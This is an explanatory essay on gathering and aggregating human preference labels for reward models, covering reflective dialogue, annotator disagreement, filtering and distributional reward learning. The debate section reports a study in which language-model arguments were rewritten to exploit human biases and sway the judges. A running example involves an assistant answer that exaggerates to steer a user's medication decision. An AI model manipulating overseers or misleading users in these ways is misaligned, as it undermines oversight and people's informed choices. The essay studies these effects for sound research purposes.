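### A chatbot that asks people to explain themselves

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system with a similar reflection step. It helps one person work out what she means by a value such as respect and produces a reward model for her alone. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, also describes the system and its results.

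Their main example is a simple game in which four agents each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid. The main agent earns rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The user has to decide whether that agent behaves respectfully. The dialogue works like this:

1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into clusters of similar behaviour and picks the most typical episode from each cluster.
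2. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent is respectful in each of these episodes.
3. A language model guesses what she is basing her decisions on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things she could consider, such as whether the agent steals apples or helps to pick up garbage.
4. She says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter to her. If her definition has changed, she can go back and explain the first episodes again.
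5. The system asks her about the new episode it is least certain about.

It measures uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where the two probabilities come from a language model that has read the conversation. An episode with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second.

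The reward model is a language model that takes the whole conversation and a text version of a new episode as input. It gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. Developers don't have to train anything, but they must run the language model on every episode they score, which can become very expensive.

Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people with the orchard game and on 9 others with Moral Machine dilemmas about driverless cars. All 30 came from the University of Waterloo. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers measured how well different models predicted those labels. One model worked like the system but without the reflective dialogue. The others were small neural networks, trained either on one person's labels or on everybody's.

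| Measure | Orchard game | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without it | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of one person's network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a shared network, 30 labels from each person | 48% | 77% |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people. Accuracy in the orchard game weights respectful and disrespectful episodes equally, so guessing would score 50%.

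The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the orchard game, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 13. The 12-point gain for driverless cars is much less certain, with an interval from 4 to 27. The dialogue model learned well from very few examples, four per person in the first study and six in the second. But in the driving study, an ordinary network with 30 labels from one person was 14 points more accurate. Labelling 50 scenarios in that study took people about 12 minutes on average, while the dialogue took 18, so asking for more labels would have been a better use of their time.

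The conversations reveal more about why people disagreed. In the orchard game, participants used 12 features between them to decide what counted as respectful. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while three people considered seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. In the driving study, 8 of the 9 participants cared about minimising casualties and 8 about traffic rules, which helps explain why a shared model worked much better there.

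### Prediction is not stability

Neither study measured whether judgments were stable. Participants labelled the scenarios only once, after the dialogue, and no comparison group skipped the dialogue. The accuracy figures therefore show that the conversation helped predict the labels that followed it, but not that reflection made those labels more stable or better considered.

Reflection may have helped people settle on a definition, or they may just have told the language model more about a definition they already had. A less welcome possibility is that people then applied the features the chatbot had suggested, which would make their labels easier to predict from the conversation. In interviews, five of the 21 participants in the orchard study said they had reconsidered their definitions after reading the suggested alternatives.

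With a few changes, the study could have tested whether participants' judgments were stable. Participants could have labelled the same scenarios before and after talking to the chatbot, with half of the participants talking to it about something unrelated. A third round of labelling a week later would have shown whether any changes lasted.

Developers could also have annotators reflect in groups. Blair and colleagues cite research on deliberative polling, in which people answer a poll, discuss the question in groups with balanced information, and answer again. Group members may raise considerations that a chatbot misses. However, they also influence one another, so their labels provide less information than the same number of independent labels.

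### A formal definition of reflective endorsement

Formal versions of these ideas are rare. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, noted that philosophers had often invoked reflective equilibrium but hardly tried to make it exact. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, define a related idea, reflective endorsement, for people who use an AI system over a long period.

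Their definition covers the whole history of the interaction, including how the person's beliefs and preferences change along the way. It requires that

D(τ; θ_T) stays within ε

where τ is the history, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and ε is a tolerance. D measures how dissatisfied she is with the history when she judges it by those final preferences. It is high if she would rather have had some readily available alternative, and low if she stands by what happened.

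Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to measure D, which parts of the history count as changeable, and how large ε should be. The result also depends on when the history ends. The man with the tablets might be grateful for answer A after three weeks but angry about it after a year, when he has learned that it exaggerated.

Another open question is how to combine different layers of preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. The man may be glad that answer A served his goal of staying well by keeping him on his tablets, but still resent the answer because he values honesty. Whether he endorses the episode depends on how much each layer counts, which the definition doesn't specify.

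Developers could adapt the definition to labels by defining D as the share of first judgments that annotators later reject. In the invented example, suppose annotators stand by their new answer in 40 of the 52 cases where they changed it. D is then 40 out of 200 first judgments, or 20%, which would exceed a tolerance of 10%. This D is much narrower than the quantity Kanwal and Tran have in mind, but developers can measure it.

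Judging everything by final preferences brings back the problem of Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories only after an AI system has converted him. Kanwal and Tran address this with separate constraints. One limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move away from where they would have gone under some baseline. Another requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences not increase on average.

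Developers can easily apply the constraint on factual errors to a reflection test by giving annotators a short factual quiz before and after the reading. If annotators know less about sertraline afterwards, their second judgments don't deserve extra trust, however firmly they hold them. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without experiments, so nobody yet knows how well any of these constraints would work.

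### When reflection has no single end point

Critics of reflective equilibrium point out that one person can reach different conclusions using the method. She may start from different judgments on different days, hear the arguments in a different order, or find that several sets of principles fit her judgments equally well. Rawls conceded much of this. He described the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

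Developers running an annotation project can therefore divide the reflection group into four and give each part a different order of arguments and a different set of similar cases. If between 76% and 81% of people choose answer B in every part, the judgment doesn't depend on the order or the cases used. If the share varies from 48% to 75%, the judgment does depend on them, and developers shouldn't treat any one of those figures as what people think on reflection.

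People may also reach different judgments after reflection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that they look for the step where their reasoning diverged and ask whether one of them made a mistake there. If neither finds a mistake, he is willing to accept that the two conflicting views may be equally justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When annotators disagree in this way, the disagreement is a result to record, since more reflection won't necessarily turn a 60 to 40 split into agreement.

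This reply works only for the routes that developers think to try. Four sets of material from the same team could all omit a consideration that would have changed everyone's mind. Developers can find some of these gaps with little effort by asking annotators what else they would want to know.

### When the helper steers

Whoever supplies the facts, cases and arguments can influence the outcome. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured how much the presentation of arguments matters when people read both sides. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one debater accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding fallacies or repeatedly returning to an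 early piece of information. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so switching the manipulated side would change the verdicts by about 17 points. The four techniques had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

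These debates aren't typical of ordinary argument, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way. The average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller. The stories also differ from most moral questions in having known solutions. But there is little reason to expect confident prose to mislead people less when they make moral judgments, since they have no solution to correct them.

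Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that order matters. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, described in the encyclopedia, provides better evidence. It found order and framing effects even in professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them.

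A one-sided style could easily distort a reflection test. An 8.6-point shift in verdicts requires at least 8.6% of judgments to change, which is more than half of the 14 points in the invented example. Developers should therefore have several people write the arguments for each side, match the arguments' length and style, and randomise which version each annotator reads. If one writer's defence of answer A persuades far more people than another's using the same facts, much of the change in judgments comes from the writing.

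Annotators may also need help to recognise manipulation. In the debate study, only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These figures don't prove that training would help, because careful readers may notice both the tricks and the evidence. Asking annotators to name the fact that changed their minds is still a sensible precaution.

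The material is meant to influence annotators to some extent. An annotator who stops preferring answer A because she has learned that withdrawal is rarely dangerous has changed her mind for a good reason. Developers can separate the effect of the facts from that of the arguments by adding a group that reads only the facts. If 20% of judgments change in that group, compared with 12% when annotators simply repeat the task and 26% when they read all the material, then the facts alone account for 8 of the 14 percentage points that the full material adds.

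### Whether there is a true value under the bias

Correcting a bias seems to assume that people have "true" values which the bias hides. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether such values correspond to anything real, whether the correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open.

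Developers can run a reflection test without assuming that an annotator has a hidden value to uncover. They show her the facts and arguments, and she decides whether to change her answer, so they never calculate what she would have said without her bias. Even if she formed her view only while reflecting, she holds it for reasons she has examined, and it may be a better guide to what she will accept than her first reaction.

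Reflection can lose information, though. An annotator may feel uneasy about frightening the man but be unable to explain why. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that evolution shaped many such reactions for circumstances that no longer exist, and that they deserve little weight. But unease can be a response to something real, such as disrespect, that she hasn't yet put into words. If developers accept a judgment only when it comes with a good argument, they will favour people who argue well. They should keep her first label and let her stand by it without giving a reason.

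The worry about abuse is the hardest to answer, because selective checking can change a result without any arguments. Suppose 120 of 200 labels favour answer A, the developers would prefer B, and people accidentally choose the answer they don't prefer about 6% of the time. At that rate, repeating all 200 comparisons would change about 24 labels. If the developers recheck only the labels for A and keep the new labels, about 12 will switch to B. After two more rounds of rechecking the remaining labels for A, only about 94 will be left, so the majority will favour B even though nobody has changed their mind.

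To avoid steering people toward a preferred answer, developers can choose the cases for reflection before they see any labels and ask everyone the same number of times. They should also publish the first judgments alongside the later ones, so that outsiders can check whether reflection moved people in both directions or only in the direction the developers wanted.

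## Turning the labels into a training set

After annotation, developers can keep a label, collect it again, give it less weight, discard it, or train a model that represents the disagreement. Suppose six of ten annotators choose answer B about stopping sertraline and four choose answer A. A majority vote records a win for B. This is sensible if the four were careless, but it discards a real view if they think the man needs kindness more than precision.

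### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one annotator had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes of the disagreement, often several for one pair. Length was the most common (38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2), while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

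The researchers inferred these causes of disagreement from the answers, without questioning the annotators or showing them the pairs again. An annotator who had stopped reading may still have chosen between answers that differed in length, so carelessness may explain more of the disagreement than the samples suggest. Developers who showed annotators some pairs more than once and asked for the reasons behind their choices can separate the causes better.

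| Cause | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | One person's labels change on exact repeats | Give her labels less weight, or discard them and ask someone else |
| Unclear instructions | Annotators explain the criterion differently | Rewrite the instructions and collect the affected labels again |
| Weak preference | People say they are unsure, and the votes split | Keep every vote |
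| Real difference of values | Each side repeats its answer and stands by it after reflection | Keep every vote and model the disagreement |

If annotators make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of that person's odds of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one careful annotator outweighs five careless ones. Developers should estimate these odds from exact repeats, because using agreement with the majority would also give less weight to people who carefully hold a minority view.

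When the instructions are unclear, annotators end up answering different questions, so combining their votes doesn't help. The revision for *Multimodal RewardBench* showed that better instructions do help.

Developers can identify weak preferences by asking annotators how sure they are. For *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on testing AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, three people judged each of 150 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the rest.

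Keeping every vote means training on B's 60% share, which gives B a lead of 0.4, instead of recording B as the certain winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using a small language model and the MultiPref labels. Majority votes gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but vote shares did better on a test of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). When the researchers trained assistants against the reward models, the majority-vote version soon led to worse answers, as judged by a larger reward model. These results are modest evidence for keeping the vote shares.

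### What 3,000 labels can buy

Suppose independent labels are right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. With 3,000 labels, developers can get 3,000 pairs at 80% accuracy, 1,000 at 89.6% or 600 at 94.2%.

To compare these options, note that a wrong label cancels out a right one. If a share q of labels is right, the average signal shrinks to 2q − 1 of its full strength. When each pair gives only a faint hint of what people value, n pairs are worth roughly

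n × (2q − 1)²

pairs without errors.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Majority is right | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 80% | 1,080 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 89.6% | 627 |
| 5 | 600 | 94.2% | 469 |

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested this trade-off with 12,000 labels on four language tasks, such as detecting offensive text and answering questions about news articles. Training on 12,000 items labelled once gave better results than training on 4,000 items labelled three times, on every task and with every model. On a sentiment task, for example, average accuracy was 61.3% with one label per item and 59.8% with three.

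They also tried labelling 10,000 items once and using the remaining 2,000 labels to get two more opinions on each of 1,000 suspicious items. The best version rechecked the items with the highest training loss, which are those whose recorded labels the model predicted worst. Accuracy on the sentiment task rose to 62.0%. Across the four tasks, the gains over single labels were only 0.1 to 0.7 points, small enough to be chance on some tasks, but rechecking items at random did noticeably worse. These tasks mostly had accepted answers. On moral questions, the model may also predict minority views poorly, so developers who recheck only suspicious labels could repeatedly challenge the same people's judgments.

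When pairs are expensive to prepare, labelling each one several times can be better value than labelling more pairs once. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, a pair labelled once costs as much as c + 1 labels, and a pair labelled three times costs as much as c + 3. By the formula above, three labels per pair are better value once c exceeds about 1.7. Invented cases that an expert must write and check could easily cost that much. Repeated labels are also necessary for test items, where a wrong label distorts the measurement, and for learning how often people disagree.

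More pairs help only if their labels contain enough information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set barely helped, but that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Label quality can also affect which training method works best. In simulations, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found that Bradley-Terry models outperformed simpler classifiers only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

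### When annotators make the same mistake

The figures for majority voting depend on annotators making errors independently. Annotators who are right 80% of the time overall might instead be right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse answer sounds more confident.

| Votes per pair | Independent errors | Shared attraction to confident wording |
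|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

With unlimited votes, the majority is right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every pair with misleadingly confident wording. It is no more accurate overall than one annotator, but all its errors favor the confidently worded response. Weighting annotators by their consistency doesn't solve this, since someone who is always misled by confident wording is perfectly consistent.

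### Keeping the pairs with large differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose discarding close pairs. They train a reward model on all the comparisons and use it to calculate each pair's preference difference, |r(A) − r(B)|. They then remove the pairs with the smallest differences and train a second reward model on the rest.

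Their argument starts from the share p of people who prefer the chosen answer. Ideally, training would give that answer a weight of p and the other answer a weight of 1 − p. With only one label per pair, it gives the chosen answer a weight of 1, which is nearly right if p is 95% but badly wrong if p is 55%. They calculate the mean squared error between the two losses as

error = [variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

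The part in brackets is small when p is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend large and consistent differences.

However, the last factor is the squared preference difference, which the filter increases. If the scores match the true shares, a single pair contributes (1 − p)² × (difference)², which is 0.008 for a difference of 0.2, 0.072 for a difference of 1 and 0.020 for a difference of 3. The closest pairs contribute least because their loss is nearly the same whichever answer wins. The formula therefore doesn't justify removing them, so any support for the filter has to come from the experiments.

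Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained assistants against the reward models and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the assistants' answers to the ones human annotators had originally chosen.

| Assistant | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
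| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

With 512 test prompts, the gains for the two larger models are too big to be due to chance alone, though the table shows the best of several filter settings. Filtering mainly made the reward models more confident and barely changed their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Results got worse when the filter removed too much data, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward models in those cases had learned an oversimplified preference.

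GPT-4 agreed with the original label on fewer than half of the pairs in the lowest fifth by preference difference and on 83% in the highest fifth, which supports the idea that close pairs have noisier labels. But the first reward model learns from the same labels that the filter is supposed to improve. If annotators favour long answers, pairs that differ greatly in length will get large preference differences, and the filter will keep them.

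Developers can also use predicted differences to decide which pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing close pairs, whereas Lin and colleagues keep pairs that are further apart. But the 2024 study used a synthetic judge instead of people. Close pairs are informative when the judge can reliably tell them apart, which people often can't. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used real crowd labels on simulated control tasks and found that none of the selection methods it tested beat random selection. Random selection is therefore a reasonable default unless a pilot shows that another method works better.

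### What SEAL measures

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs on which a reward model still contradicts its training labels after training. It defines alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the answer the human rejected. The paper measures this share on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, using an open reward model trained on those pairs and an earlier version that was not.

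| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the human before and after training | 48% |
| Agreed only after training | 26% |
| Disagreed before and after training | 18% |
| Agreed before training but not after | 8% |

Alignment resistance is the sum of the last two rows, 26% of all pairs. (The abstract words this as if it applied only to pairs on which a language model also disagreed with the human.)

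Ordinary human disagreement could produce the same figure, even though the name "alignment resistance" suggests that the model resists training. If two annotators agree on 65% of comparisons and all pairs are equally hard, each annotator sides with the majority about 77% of the time. A reward model that always ranked the majority's choice higher would then have an alignment resistance of about 23%, and more if some pairs were harder than others.

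Revel and colleagues attribute part of the result to ambiguous pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmful or not, and in 73% of pairs the marks did not distinguish the two answers. Yes-or-no marks miss small differences, but the researchers also read some pairs themselves and often could not tell the answers apart. The reward model's scores for the two answers were usually close too, so slight changes could reverse their order. When another language model reworded a sample of the answers, agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, apparently because the tone had become more or less positive.

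When GPT-4 Turbo preferred one answer, it agreed with the human label on 86% of pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both before and after training, but on only 34% of pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The human labels on the second group may be wrong, or the two models may share a bias from similar training text. Developers should have people judge these pairs again before discarding the original labels.

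### Learning a distribution of scores

When people's values differ, a single score has to combine them somehow. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that information is worth 10 points to each poorer student and −1 point to each richer student. If 20% of students are poorer, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of students prefer an answer without it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that answer 1.4 higher.

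The researchers prove that, when comparisons cover all the options equally, Bradley-Terry training ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose. No method can always recover each option's average benefit from comparisons alone. Regression on honest ratings could recover it, but would give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

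They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also calculate

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

which falls when something missing from the data, such as the annotator's income, affects the labels. On the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89, and on the harmlessness half it was 0.77. When the researchers mixed the halves without saying which question each label answered, it dropped to 0.53. Developers could use such a drop as a warning that annotators are answering different questions.

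Predicting a distribution of scores helps only if developers use more than its average. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by average score, but only 13% when they were ranked by the bottom of each answer's distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Scoring by the bottom of the distribution gives a small dissatisfied group nearly a veto, which may be right for dangerous requests but makes little sense for matters of taste, such as styles of poetry.

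### Whether models recognise disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell divisive pairs from pairs on which people agree. An ordinary regression model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it. They measured detection with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a divisive pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models reached 0.40 to 0.49, even when trained on every individual label. Their distributional models reached 0.58 to 0.65 and predicted which answer people preferred about as well as the single-score models did.

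A figure of 0.65 is better than guessing, but a filter based on it would make many mistakes. It could still help developers decide which pairs need more annotators.

Comparisons don't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse labels per answer solve this problem, one for whether it reaches a low standard and one for a high standard. For example, suppose the standards are set at scores of 0 and 1. If 84% of people think an answer reaches the low standard and 50% think it reaches the high one, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

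With these labels, the small model trained on MultiPref reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, up from 73.2%. The coarse labels came from other AI models, so part of the gain may be knowledge copied from them. Asking human annotators to rate each answer as bad, acceptable or good would provide the same kind of information.

A normal distribution also fits poorly when annotators split into two opposed camps. If half rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, the model puts the peak at 3, a score nobody gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) allows several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human judgments often form clusters or opposite camps, and that its model is more likely to predict multiple peaks when people disagree more. Even with better predictions, developers still have to decide whose view the assistant should follow.

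### What filtering removes

Many projects remove pairs that annotators disagree on. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, and reports an alpha of 0.701. Some of that agreement comes from the filter, as with the filtered labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

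To see the danger, suppose that 800 of 1,000 pairs contain answers to everyday questions, and annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time. The other 200 contain answers to moral questions that split people 60 to 40. Three people judge each pair, and the developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree.

| | Everyday pairs | Moral pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 |
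| After filtering | 584 | 56 |
| Majority's share of the verdicts after filtering | 99.9% | 77% |

Moral questions fall from 20% of the data to 9%, and the minority's share drops from 40% to 23%. Agreement is now perfect, even though the annotators were no more careful.

If the developers filter the test set the same way, they also hide the damage. A reward model that is right on 95% of everyday pairs and 50% of moral pairs would score 91% on the filtered test and 86% on the full one. The filtered test barely measures the model's accuracy on moral pairs, where human judgment was most needed.

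Removing annotators instead of pairs has similar risks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can change verdicts on harm. Developers can safely remove labels for reasons unrelated to the verdict, such as an answer that failed to load. If they remove labels because annotators disagree, they should keep those labels in a separate file and test the reward model on those pairs too.

### A final check with better labels

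Developers can compare candidate training sets with a test that doesn't rely on the same labelling process:

1. Before collecting any training labels, they set aside a random sample of 400 pairs, with extra moral cases so that these can have their own result.
2. They have several people judge each pair with enough time, reliable sources and, where the question calls for it, an expert. The annotators then go through the reflection procedure.
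3. They train the same reward model on each candidate set, for example single labels, majority votes, vote shares and filtered pairs. Each candidate should cost the same to collect.
4. They compare the errors separately for each subject and for agreed and divided pairs. Where people remain divided after reflection, they check whether the model predicts the split.

Every reward model is tested on the same pairs, so only the pairs on which two models differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 60 of the 400 pairs and one is right on 40 of these, it leads by 20 pairs, or 5 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is √60 / 400, or about 2 points.

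If annotators share a bias, more labels from the same process can't replace a test against carefully checked labels. Suppose that in some pairs the shorter answer is better, but 60% of hurried annotators choose the longer one. On those pairs, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer agrees with 60% of their held-out labels, while one that always picks the better answer agrees with only 40%. If 75% of annotators choose the shorter answer after careful checking and reflection, the first model's score falls to 25% and the second's rises to 75%.

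*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found in simulations that spending a test budget on more answers per prompt made the test better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, though the benefit soon faded. The extra answers didn't help much in predicting the results of reinforcement learning, so developers should also train an assistant with each of the leading reward models and have the careful annotators judge the assistants' answers.

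None of the studies described here compared candidate training sets against labels gathered after reflection, so nobody knows how often the check would change which set is chosen. The check also can't reveal biases that labelers still have under better conditions, such as a liking for the congratulations in answer A.
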